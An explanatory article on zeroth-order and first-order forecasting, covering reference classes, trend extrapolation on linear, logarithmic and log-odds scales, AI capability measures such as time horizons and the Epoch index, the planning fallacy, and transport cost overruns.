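# Zeroth-order and first-order forecasting: reference classes, anchors and trend extrapolation

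## What zeroth-order and first-order forecasts are

People who have very little data tend to forecast with one of two simple rules. A zeroth-order forecast is a prediction that a quantity will equal its present value, or the average of similar past cases. A first-order forecast is a prediction that the quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. For example, if a tenant's rent has risen by 4% in each of the last few years, a zeroth-order forecast is that next year's rent will match this year's, and a first-order forecast is that it will rise another 4%.

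The terms "zeroth-order" and "first-order" forecast come from Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician who taught a forecasting course at the University of California, Berkeley. In the overview to *Jacob Steinhardt's forecasting course lecture notes*, he distinguishes forecasting from statistical modelling, which needs plenty of closely related data. The course was meant for questions with roughly ten data points or fewer, where a forecaster has to rely on loosely similar cases and general knowledge of the world.

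Decades before these methods got their names, the futurologist Herman Kahn identified simple extrapolation of current trends and the use of historical examples as the two most basic ways of studying the future. His essay is on the website of the Hudson Institute, the think tank he helped found. Kahn thought that journalists using simple extrapolation had often predicted better than very skilled scientists and engineers.

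### Homework and an epidemic

Steinhardt's lecture *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* opens with a student estimating how long a homework assignment will take. The last three assignments each took between 12 and 16 hours. But the student estimates each problem separately, allowing two hours for the hard one, and gets a total of about 7 hours, so starting the afternoon before the deadline looks safe.

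Steinhardt advises ignoring the individual problems, recalling the last three to five similar cases, and giving their average. The student's three past assignments took between 12 and 16 hours on average, so the guess was probably about half of what it should have been. Those assignments are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to predict it. The student's mistake is an example of the planning fallacy, the common tendency to underestimate how long a task will take.

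Steinhardt's example of a first-order forecast is the coronavirus in February 2020. Someone thinking about it that month could have assumed that the state of the world in general, the number of free intensive-care beds, or the number of Covid cases would stay constant. Steinhardt suspects that most people would have rejected constant case numbers, yet they still assumed that the world at the end of March would look as it did in mid-February. A better approach was to plot the cases, extrapolate the trend, and use the projected cases to predict what would happen to the hospitals and everything else.

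In the United Kingdom, confirmed cases per million people stayed flat until February 23 and then began to climb. A straight line drawn between February 15 and February 25 rises by about 0.002 cases per million per day, or about one additional case a week in a country of some 67 million people. The line pointed in the right direction, but its slope, taken literally, gave no reason to prepare. The first-order forecast became useful only after a change of scale.

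### The mathematics behind the names

"Order" here has the meaning it has in calculus, where a smooth curve near a known point can be approximated by a constant, a line, a parabola and so on. Write f(t) for the value of the quantity now and h for the horizon, the distance into the future. The slope f′(t) is the rate at which the quantity is changing, and the curvature f″(t) is the rate at which the slope itself is changing. The zeroth-order forecast that repeats the latest value, or no-change forecast, is then

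f(t + h) ≈ f(t)

and the first-order forecast is

f(t + h) ≈ f(t) + f′(t)h.

Taylor's theorem, in the form given in *Taylor's Theorem and the Accuracy of Linearization*, a chapter of a numerical analysis course, gives the size of the error in each case. The no-change forecast misses by f′(c)h, the slope times the horizon, and the straight line misses by f″(c)h²/2, the curvature times half the square of the horizon. Here c is some moment between now and the target date, usually a different one in each formula. Doubling the horizon therefore roughly doubles the first error and roughly quadruples the second.

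Over a short horizon h² is very small, and the line should be much more accurate than the no-change forecast if the forecaster knows the slope. Over a long horizon this advantage can disappear. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and is rising by 10 a year, but the slope falls steadily by 4 a year. After one year the quantity is at 108, so the no-change forecast of 100 is off by 8 and the line, at 110, is off by 2. After three years the quantity is at 112, so the no-change forecast is off by 12 and the line, at 130, is off by 18. The two errors are equal at two and a half years, which is the initial slope divided by the size of the curvature. By year five the quantity is back at 100, so the no-change forecast is exactly right and the line is off by 50.

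Things go differently when the slope is increasing. Under exponential growth a quantity grows by the same percentage in every equal period, so the amount added keeps getting larger. The doubling time, which is the time the quantity takes to double, then stays constant. Steinhardt puts the doubling time of Covid cases in early 2020 at perhaps 4.5 days, a pace that later slowed; it corresponds to growth of about 17% a day. Here is what happens to 300 cases at that pace, next to the two forecasts:

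| Days ahead | Cases if the doubling continues | No-change forecast | Straight line from day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 300 | 346 |
| 9 | 1,200 | 300 | 716 |
| 30 | about 30,500 | 300 | 1,686 |

The line beats no-change in every row. By day 30 that is little comfort, since the line falls short by a factor of 18.

The remedy is to draw the line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth is a straight line on this scale. Its curvature is zero, so the error term f″(c)h²/2 vanishes, and a first-order forecast of the logarithm gives exactly the 30,500 in the last row as long as the doubling time holds. In the British data, Steinhardt found that the logarithmic line fitted poorly between late January and late February 2020, but much better from the end of February to the middle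 of March, when it predicted many more cases than the ordinary line. A first-order forecast is therefore incomplete until the forecaster names the scale. "It will keep growing at the same rate" can mean the same number of cases a day or the same percentage a day, and in the table those differ by almost 29,000 cases within a month.

Taylor's theorem assumes the slope is known, but a forecaster has to estimate it from a few noisy readings. Any error in that estimate is multiplied by h in the forecast, in addition to the error from curvature. With noisy enough data, the linear forecast can be less accurate than the no-change forecast even one step ahead.

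Forecasters of AI often apply the logarithmic line to the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times human experts on a set of tasks and then fits a curve to each system's success rate against those times. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). METR (2026) stresses that the figure refers to the human labour replaced, and that AI systems are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve. People easily mistake it for the length of time an AI can work alone. Individual figures are rough. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The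 trend across many models is of more interest, and in its January update METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubles about every 196 days.

### Averaging similar cases and assuming no change

Steinhardt's lecture uses "zeroth-order" for two procedures. In the homework example, the forecaster averages several finished cases. In the example of intensive-care beds, the forecaster assumes that one quantity will stay at its current value. The procedures need different evidence and can give different answers, although Steinhardt justifies both with the loose but reasonable idea that the world is roughly constant and today will look like yesterday.

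The Taylor formulas support only the no-change forecast, because f(t) in them is the current value of the quantity being forecast. They don't show whether three old problem sets resemble a new one, which depends on how well the forecaster has chosen the cases.

CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, adopts both of Steinhardt's terms, along with this ambiguity. It introduces zeroth-order forecasting by observing that tomorrow often looks much like today. Its worked example then estimates how fast AI might go from safe to dangerous capabilities, based partly on how quickly nuclear technology moved from peaceful to military uses. That comparison does not rely on tomorrow resembling today. The chapter's first-order example is more straightforward. It notes that the computing power used to train leading AI models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010, a doubling time of just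 under six months.

Statisticians distinguish the two procedures even when both use the history of a single quantity. Nau (2014), in *Forecasting with moving averages*, describes them as opposite extremes. The "mean model" predicts that tomorrow's value will be the average of all values so far, while the "random walk model" predicts that it will be the same as today's, ignoring all earlier values. On a sample series that wandered slowly up and down, the two did about equally badly, with typical errors of 121 and 122. An average of just the last five values did better, with a typical error of 102. But averages lag behind trends. According to Nau, a five-period average runs about three periods behind, so the more steadily a quantity is moving, the stronger the case for using only its latest value or for adding a trend.

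Regression, the standard technique for fitting a line to data, can produce both kinds of forecast. A zeroth-order forecast built from past cases is the equation Y = b₀, where b₀ is the intercept and its best-fitting value is the average of the cases. A first-order forecast adds a slope, b₁, giving Y = b₀ + b₁X. If X is the date, the equation describes a trend over time, which is what Steinhardt means by first-order.

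But X could be any feature that differs between cases. Suppose the student rates the last three assignments 6, 7 and 8 for difficulty, and they took 12, 14 and 16 hours. Each point of difficulty then adds two hours, so a new assignment rated 11 should take 22 hours, whereas the plain average gives 14. The 22-hour forecast still uses the reference class but adjusts for the new assignment's greater difficulty. It relies on the pattern holding well beyond the hardest assignment the student has done.

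### Outside view and inside view

The homework example can also be described in terms from psychology. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) separated knowledge about the particular case from knowledge about outcomes in similar cases. For a new novel, the first kind includes its author, style and plot, and the second includes the sales figures of other novels. They argued that people rely far too heavily on the particulars, and recommended that someone forecasting a project ask how long similar projects usually take before asking what might go wrong with this one.

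Predicting from similar cases later became known as the outside view, and predicting from the details of the case itself as the inside view. The student's 7 hours came from the inside view and the 12 to 16 hours from the outside view. Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), an early paper to use the terms, attributes overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view's reliance on plans and scenarios.

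The distinction between zeroth-order and first-order forecasts is different from the one between the outside view and the inside view. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo listed the things that people discussing AI were calling "outside view" and "inside view". Trend extrapolation was on the outside-view list, and also on the inside-view list when it came with an argument for why that particular trend was the right one to extend. Kokotajlo concluded that "outside view" had originally meant little more than forecasting from reference classes, that looser uses of the term relied on its good reputation, and that people would do better to name the method they had used.

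### One series, forecast both ways

Steinhardt's lecture includes a table of annual deportations from the United States from 2001 to 2016, and asks how many there were in 2018. The last five figures are 415,636 for 2012, 432,281 for 2013, 405,239 for 2014, 325,668 for 2015 and 332,227 for 2016. The answer was 337,287. Four simple forecasts, all made from the table alone and all looking two years ahead, come out like this:

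| Forecast | Working | Result for 2018 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroth-order, no change | 2016 value | 332,227 | 1.5% too low |
| Zeroth-order, average | mean of 2012–2016 | 382,210 | 13% too high |
| First-order, from 2013 | 332,227 − 2 × 33,351 | 265,524 | 21% too low |
| First-order, from 2001 | 332,227 + 2 × 9,547 | 351,320 | 4% too high |

Both first-order forecasts use the average yearly change between the starting year and 2016. The two zeroth-order answers differ by 50,000 because the five-year average includes the high figures of 2012 to 2014. The two first-order answers differ on whether deportations were rising or falling.

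The no-change forecast came closest, but Steinhardt called this a trick question and had picked it to show a zeroth-order forecast working well. The trend forecast does better on an earlier stretch of the same table. At the end of 2006, the latest figure was 280,974, and the number had risen by an average of 23,292 a year over the previous three years. The no-change forecast for 2008 is therefore 280,974, and the trend forecast is 327,558. The actual figure was 359,795, so the no-change forecast was 22% too low and the trend forecast was 9% too low.

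## Choosing the quantity to forecast and its scale

The question about deportations named the quantity to forecast, but most questions are vaguer. Someone who wants to know how bad an epidemic will get, or how capable AI will be next year, first has to choose a quantity to measure, and that choice can matter more than the forecasting rule.

In late February 2020, even a trend line for free intensive-care beds would have shown little change, as Steinhardt notes in *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, while the trend in cases pointed to a crisis. Suppose a hypothetical region has 300 intensive-care beds, all free before the outbreak, and 300 cases that double every 4.5 days, and that 2% of all cases so far occupy a bed. Patients fill 6 beds on day 0 and 38 on day 12. A straight line through those two points predicts 227 free beds on day 25, but patients fill 282 beds by then, and the region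 runs out a day later. Extrapolating cases on a logarithmic scale and taking 2% of the result gives the correct forecast.

Cases are a better quantity to forecast because they drive the demand for beds and grow by a steady percentage. But the forecaster must then convert cases to beds using the 2%, which may be wrong. Forecasters of AI face the same trade-off, and their conversion is usually much less certain than the trend.

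### What forecasters count in AI

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is among the easiest quantities to extrapolate because it has no fixed maximum and has grown by a large factor nearly every year. The factor depends on the period, though. Steinhardt estimated in his notes that compute for the largest experiments grew about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018, but the two most recent record-holders when he updated the notes suggested only a doubling each year. Compute is also only an input, so predicting what a model will be able to do takes a further step. It also leaves out better algorithms, which get more from the same computing power.

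Revenue comes at the other end of the process, once products are sold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates the combined annualised revenue of the leading AI companies (their current rate of sales scaled up to a full year) at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 and $30.4 billion a year later. This revenue shows that customers find the products worth paying for. But revenue can rise because more people subscribe to the same model, and it doesn't reflect what a company's unreleased models can do.

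Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, measure ability more directly, but each covers a limited range of difficulty, and the problems tend to be ones a computer can mark. Epoch AI gives the example of RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine-learning problems that METR assembled to track the automation of AI research. The tasks are clean, with good feedback and little going on in parallel, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. A high score therefore doesn't imply that AI could automate AI research.

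Researchers have tried to overcome the limits of single benchmarks either by combining many of them into an index or by measuring the time horizon. Both approaches depend heavily on the choice of scale.

### Linear, logarithmic and log-odds scales

Extrapolating AI revenue on a linear scale can give a much lower forecast than extrapolating it on a logarithmic scale. Revenue grew by $24 billion in 2025, so a straight line on a linear scale reaches $54 billion at the end of 2026. It also grew 4.75-fold, so a straight line on a logarithmic scale reaches $144 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Seven months into the year, the linear forecast was $44 billion and the logarithmic one was $75 billion, so both were too low, but the linear one by much more.

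A logarithmic scale has no ceiling, so it doesn't work for percentages. For example, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, a 20-fold increase. Another year at that rate would bring the score to 828%, when the maximum is 100%.

The log-odds scale avoids this. For a score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the odds of success are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

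L = ln(p/(1−p)).

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 90% has 2.2 and a score of 99% has 4.6. The step from 90% to 99% is therefore as long as the step from 50% to about 92%. As a score p approaches 0 or 1, its log-odds go to minus or plus infinity, so a straight line on this scale never crosses 0% or 100%. The forecaster converts a forecast log-odds L back into a score with p = 1/(1+e^(−L)).

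The FrontierMath score rose over the year from 2% (log-odds of −3.89) to 40.7% (−0.38), a gain of 3.52 in log-odds. Adding the same gain again gives log-odds of 3.14, which is a score of 96%. The linear forecast is 40.7% plus another 38.7 percentage points, or 79%.

The 2% start has a rival, however. Epoch AI also gives a starting score of 24%, which takes in the result of OpenAI's o3 model. From there the gain over 2025 was only 0.78 on the log-odds scale, or 16.7 percentage points. The forecasts look quite different:

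| Score taken for the end of 2024 | Scale | Forecast for the end of September 2026 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Linear | 70% | 79% |
| 2% | Log-odds | 91% | 96% |
| 24% | Linear | 53% | 57% |
| 24% | Log-odds | 55% | 60% |

The best score had reached 94% by September, according to Todd. The log-odds forecast from 2% was close, and the other three were far too low. Changing the scale moved the year-end forecast by 17 points when the starting score was 2% and by 3 points with the other start. Changing the start moved it by 22 points on the linear scale and by 36 on the log-odds scale.

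Someone asking what AI could do at the end of 2024 should have used the newer score, 24%, rather than the older starting value. But a slope calculated from just after a jump leaves the jump out, and jumps may be part of how the quantity normally grows. Here the score rose by 2.7 units of log-odds with o3, by 0.8 in all of 2025, and by 3.1 in the first nine months of 2026. Two points don't give a reliable rate when progress is this uneven. A forecaster with only these figures would have done best to extrapolate from both starting values and report a range from about 60% to 96%.

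The scores also have to cover the same problems. FrontierMath has a main set, in tiers 1 to 3, and a harder Tier 4, and scores from the two can't be combined in one series. The last two points seem to belong together, since Todd's own series runs from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September. This agreement doesn't cover the starting scores of 2% and 24%, so a careful forecaster would check which problems each was measured on before trusting either slope.

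### Why it is better to calculate than to judge by eye

People are bad at extending exponential growth by intuition, a tendency psychologists call exponential growth bias. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to extrapolate exponentially growing series, shown as either numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give an answer below a tenth of the correct value. The faster the series grew, the larger the underestimate. Explaining exponential growth to participants did not improve their answers.

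Experienced forecasters can misread the scale. Todd expected faster progress on FrontierMath than most forecasters did, but still far too little, and later attributed part of the error to this mistake. He had not fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a log curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, and had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. On the log-odds scale, the equivalent rise from 10% ends at about 18.5%, so doubling is roughly right for low scores. It fails for higher scores, since doubling 60% gives 120%.

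### How the Epoch index works

A single benchmark can only tell models apart over part of the range. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. At the other extreme, strong recent models would all get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older and easier test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which joins many benchmarks into one long scale. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows an S-shaped curve:

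score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so they are 3 units apart.

Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores together. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande. The published index uses different units, so GPT-5 was at about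 2.7 on the first version and is at 150 on the current one. The difference between two models' scores can be meaningful on such a scale, but the ratio can't show that one model is twice as capable as the other.

The dates of the models play no part in the fitting, yet the capability of the best models turned out to rise in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. This also gives a reason for putting benchmark scores on the log-odds scale. Rearranging the formula gives

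ln(p/(1−p)) = α(C − D),

so if capability rises steadily, the log-odds of the score on any one benchmark rise steadily too. The 96% forecast for FrontierMath quietly relied on this assumption.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a model. Their formula predicted scores on most benchmarks reasonably well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Someone forecasting AI's effect on a particular job may therefore learn more from a narrow benchmark close to that job than from the index.

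A more basic objection is that the formula determines the size of each step. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because of how psychologists construct the scale. Other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well but give somewhat different gaps. Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall picture and is more worried that the tests change along with the models. The index shows faster progress from about mid-2024, when developers moved to "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Around the same time, researchers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which were the new models' strengths. On average, these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, so some of the apparent acceleration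 might come from the tests. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, but the possibility is a good reason to trust the index more for ranking models than for detecting a change of pace.

### The scale of the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon as a way to express AI performance in human terms. Hours have a true zero, and two hours are twice as long as one, so the horizon appears to be a ratio scale, which the index is not.

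Ho and colleagues compared index scores with METR's horizons for the same models and found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the index. Their formula gives the horizon in minutes as e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the index score. The best models gain 0.55 units on the index in a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6, a doubling time of about four months. Lewis points out that a chart of the index and a chart of the horizon in hours show essentially the same trend on different scales, although the first rises in a gentle line and the second curves steeply upward.

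Lewis also shows what happens if hours are treated as amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 5 hours, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of about 12. Measured in hours, that single update would be a larger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale it is 1.3 doublings, which is large but not absurd. Lewis suggests that the exponential curve may reflect how people work. If the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets steadily harder, steady improvement in AI would produce exponential growth in the horizon.

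Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps in task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost linearly outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. A forecaster who extrapolated the pace at which models moved through the easier range would overestimate later progress.

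Measurement is also getting harder at the top of the range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test has few very long tasks, METR often had to guess how long those would take a person, and the best models now solve nearly everything in it. The growth rate seems more certain than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 up or down. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were stronger on the harder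 tasks, which remains untested.

### From the benchmark to the workplace

The tasks behind METR's chart come from software engineering. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, people who share the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. That conclusion depends on the separate claim that the trend on the tests carries over to ordinary work.

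In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) checked 80% time horizons estimated from models' Epoch index scores against figures from inside two AI companies. The figures came from OpenAI's November post *Research acceleration* (2026) and Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model. The estimated horizon was 33 times the model's horizon on internal work at OpenAI, and 41 times at Google. For the best model available on September 1, the same method gave 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of roughly 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also compared the internal figures with AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, and found that the scenario's horizons were more than 110 times too long.

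The size of the gap depends on the success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. An agent that succeeds almost half the time on tasks of that length, but reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes, must be succeeding or failing for reasons other than length. Udinmwen's other figures fit this. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. An average over such different kinds of work is a poor guide to performance on either.

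Descriptions in words can be even harder to compare. In an earlier post, from September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with a 12-minute horizon, because an agent can complete some tasks of a given length while failing most of them. OpenAI also warned in the post that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity, such as code written and experiments run, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

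One of the three objections Naam records to the comparison is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure. Naam derives the long horizons from index scores, and the conversion magnifies errors. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a score that is 0.2 units too high doubles the horizon. But a 33-fold gap would require an error of 0.95 units, or about 21 months of progress, so errors in the index are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

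Anthropic might also be far ahead of the other two companies. It has published less detailed internal figures, and Naam's comparison makes little use of them. A lead for Anthropic could help explain why the best model's estimated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, but not the factor of 33, which comes from comparing each model with itself.

A stronger objection is that some internal tasks may be impossible. METR's human testers completed most of its tasks, but employees may give an agent tasks that nobody could do as described. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the agent has to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any length. In either case, the 80% horizon reflects the mix of tasks as much as the model's ability, and the 50% horizon is a fairer comparison.

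Evidence from METR points the same way as Naam's, though less dramatically. In November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgment and whose answers can't be checked quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the tests and considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and coding and much harder where success takes months to recognise, as in choosing a research direction.

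These results concern the level of performance, but a first-order forecast depends on its rate of change. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it, and estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check.

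The forecast depends heavily on whether internal horizons are only shorter than benchmark horizons or also growing more slowly. If they are always 33 times shorter, the workplace is about five doublings behind. That is a delay of 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 2.7 years at METR's doubling time of 196 days, which is close to Todd's estimate. The benchmark trend would still be a good guide if its dates were shifted by that delay. But Naam finds that from June to October OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, so the delay would be getting longer. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to show whether it is. METR's judgment tasks won't soon show this either, since Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

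## Making a forecast from a reference class

The student in *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting* could average three old assignments, but the average ignores anything the student knows about the new one. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure that combines both kinds of information and weights them according to the forecaster's past accuracy.

### The procedure, step by step

The forecaster starts by choosing a class of past cases with known outcomes. For a new book, this could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardback novels in general. A broader class supplies more data, but its members have less in common with the new book. Sometimes using a different quantity makes cases easier to compare. For example, the development costs of two unrelated technologies are hard to compare, but the percentages by which the projects went over budget can go in the same class.

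The next step is to collect the outcomes, including failures, and work out their average and spread. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to need 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert in curriculum development, then tried to recall similar teams at the same stage. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert thought this team was slightly below average, which places it in the slower half of the distribution, with perhaps more than a 40% chance of never finishing. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

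The forecaster then makes an estimate from the details of the new case, and asks how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before. The measure is the correlation r, which is 0 if the estimates were useless and 1 if they were perfect. The last step moves the estimate towards the class average:

forecast = class mean + r × (own estimate − class mean).

The best way to find r is to compare a written record of past estimates with what happened. A forecaster without such a record can estimate q, the fraction of the time they would correctly predict which of two cases will have the higher outcome. Then r is roughly 2q − 1. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when similar books sell 4,000 on average. The publisher would correctly pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, so r is 0.6 and the forecast is 4,000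 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. Forecasters tend to overestimate r because they remember their successes and outcomes look more predictable in hindsight.

For the homework, the class mean is 14 hours and the student's own estimate is 7. Suppose r is 0.3, which corresponds to picking the longer of two assignments 65% of the time. The forecast is then

14 + 0.3 × (7 − 14) = 11.9 hours.

This forecast may still be too low, because the formula corrects estimates that are too extreme but doesn't correct a habit of guessing low. If the student always guesses about 7 hours for assignments that take 14, a guess of 7 is no sign that this one is shorter than usual, and the forecast should be 14. To check for this using Kahneman and Tversky's method, the student would compare the share of past assignments that looked easier than this one with the share that took less than 7 hours. The formula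 is appropriate if the two shares are about equal. No past assignment took less than 7 hours, so this one would have to look easier than all of them. Otherwise, the student should look up old guesses as well as old completion times, and correct for the usual overrun.

A forecast also needs a range. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. At r = 0.3 it is 95% as wide, so the student's knowledge of this assignment barely reduces the uncertainty. People's intuitive ranges are usually much too narrow. When people gave ranges that they thought had only a 2% chance of missing the true value, the ranges typically missed it more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature did much better, probably because they faced similar situations repeatedly and soon learned the outcome.

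Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested their procedure. They also expected experts to object that it would almost never predict an exceptional outcome. They answered that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional. That argument is good for a publisher, but weaker where missing a rare disaster does far more harm than a false alarm.

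### Experiments on the planning fallacy

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured how far people's time estimates fall short. In the first of its five studies, 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses predicted when they would submit them. The average prediction was 33.9 days, but the 33 students who had finished when the records ended took an average of 55.5 days. Only 30% met their predicted date, and fewer than half met even the date they had given assuming that everything went as badly as it possibly could.

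In the second study, 104 students each described a school project and another task that they intended to finish within a week. They expected the school projects to take 5.8 days, but the ones they finished took 10.7. They were 74% sure of meeting their predictions, and 37% did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. The predictions were still somewhat informative, since they correlated with actual times at 0.36 for school projects and 0.77 for the theses. A good correction would therefore keep the estimate and add the usual overrun.

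To find out why people ignore their own history, Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a project. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the project, and only 7% concerned past experience. In the next study, the researchers tested whether reminders would help by giving 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline of one or two weeks. The computer recorded when they finished. One group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. Another group also worked out what finish date this implied for the tutorial and described how they might come to finish on that date.

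| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling past experience had little effect on its own. Applying that experience to the tutorial removed the optimistic bias because overly pessimistic predictions now balanced overly optimistic ones, but individual predictions were no more accurate.

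Copying the past directly would have produced a larger bias than the one in the group with no reminder. The students said they usually finished 1.3 days before a deadline, which implies an average of about 9 days for the tutorial, more than two days too long. Their memories may have been wrong, or a one-hour tutorial may have been unlike their usual assignments. Either problem can make a reference class misleading, so it is better to use written records and check that the cases are similar.

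### Cost overruns in British transport

According to Flyvbjerg, construction costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for rail projects, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. In 2004, the UK's Department for Transport and the Treasury adopted a method that Flyvbjerg had developed with the consultancy Cowi. Forecasters use it to predict the percentage overrun, so a small road and a large one can belong to the same class.

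The reference class for roads contained 172 completed projects. Half had overrun by no more than about 15%, and 80% by no more than 32%. These percentages became "uplifts" to add to the cost estimate for a new road. If planners estimate £100 million, they need a budget of £115 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £132 million for an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg recommends the lower figure for an investor with many projects, where savings on one can pay for overruns on another, and the higher figure for a single project with no other source of money.

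Reviewers first used the uplifts on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, which made about £320 million. The rail uplift of 40% gave a budget of £357 million, with an even chance of being enough, and the uplift of 57% gave £400 million, with an 80% chance. The reviewers thought these figures were probably still too low, because the project was at an earlier stage than those in the reference class.

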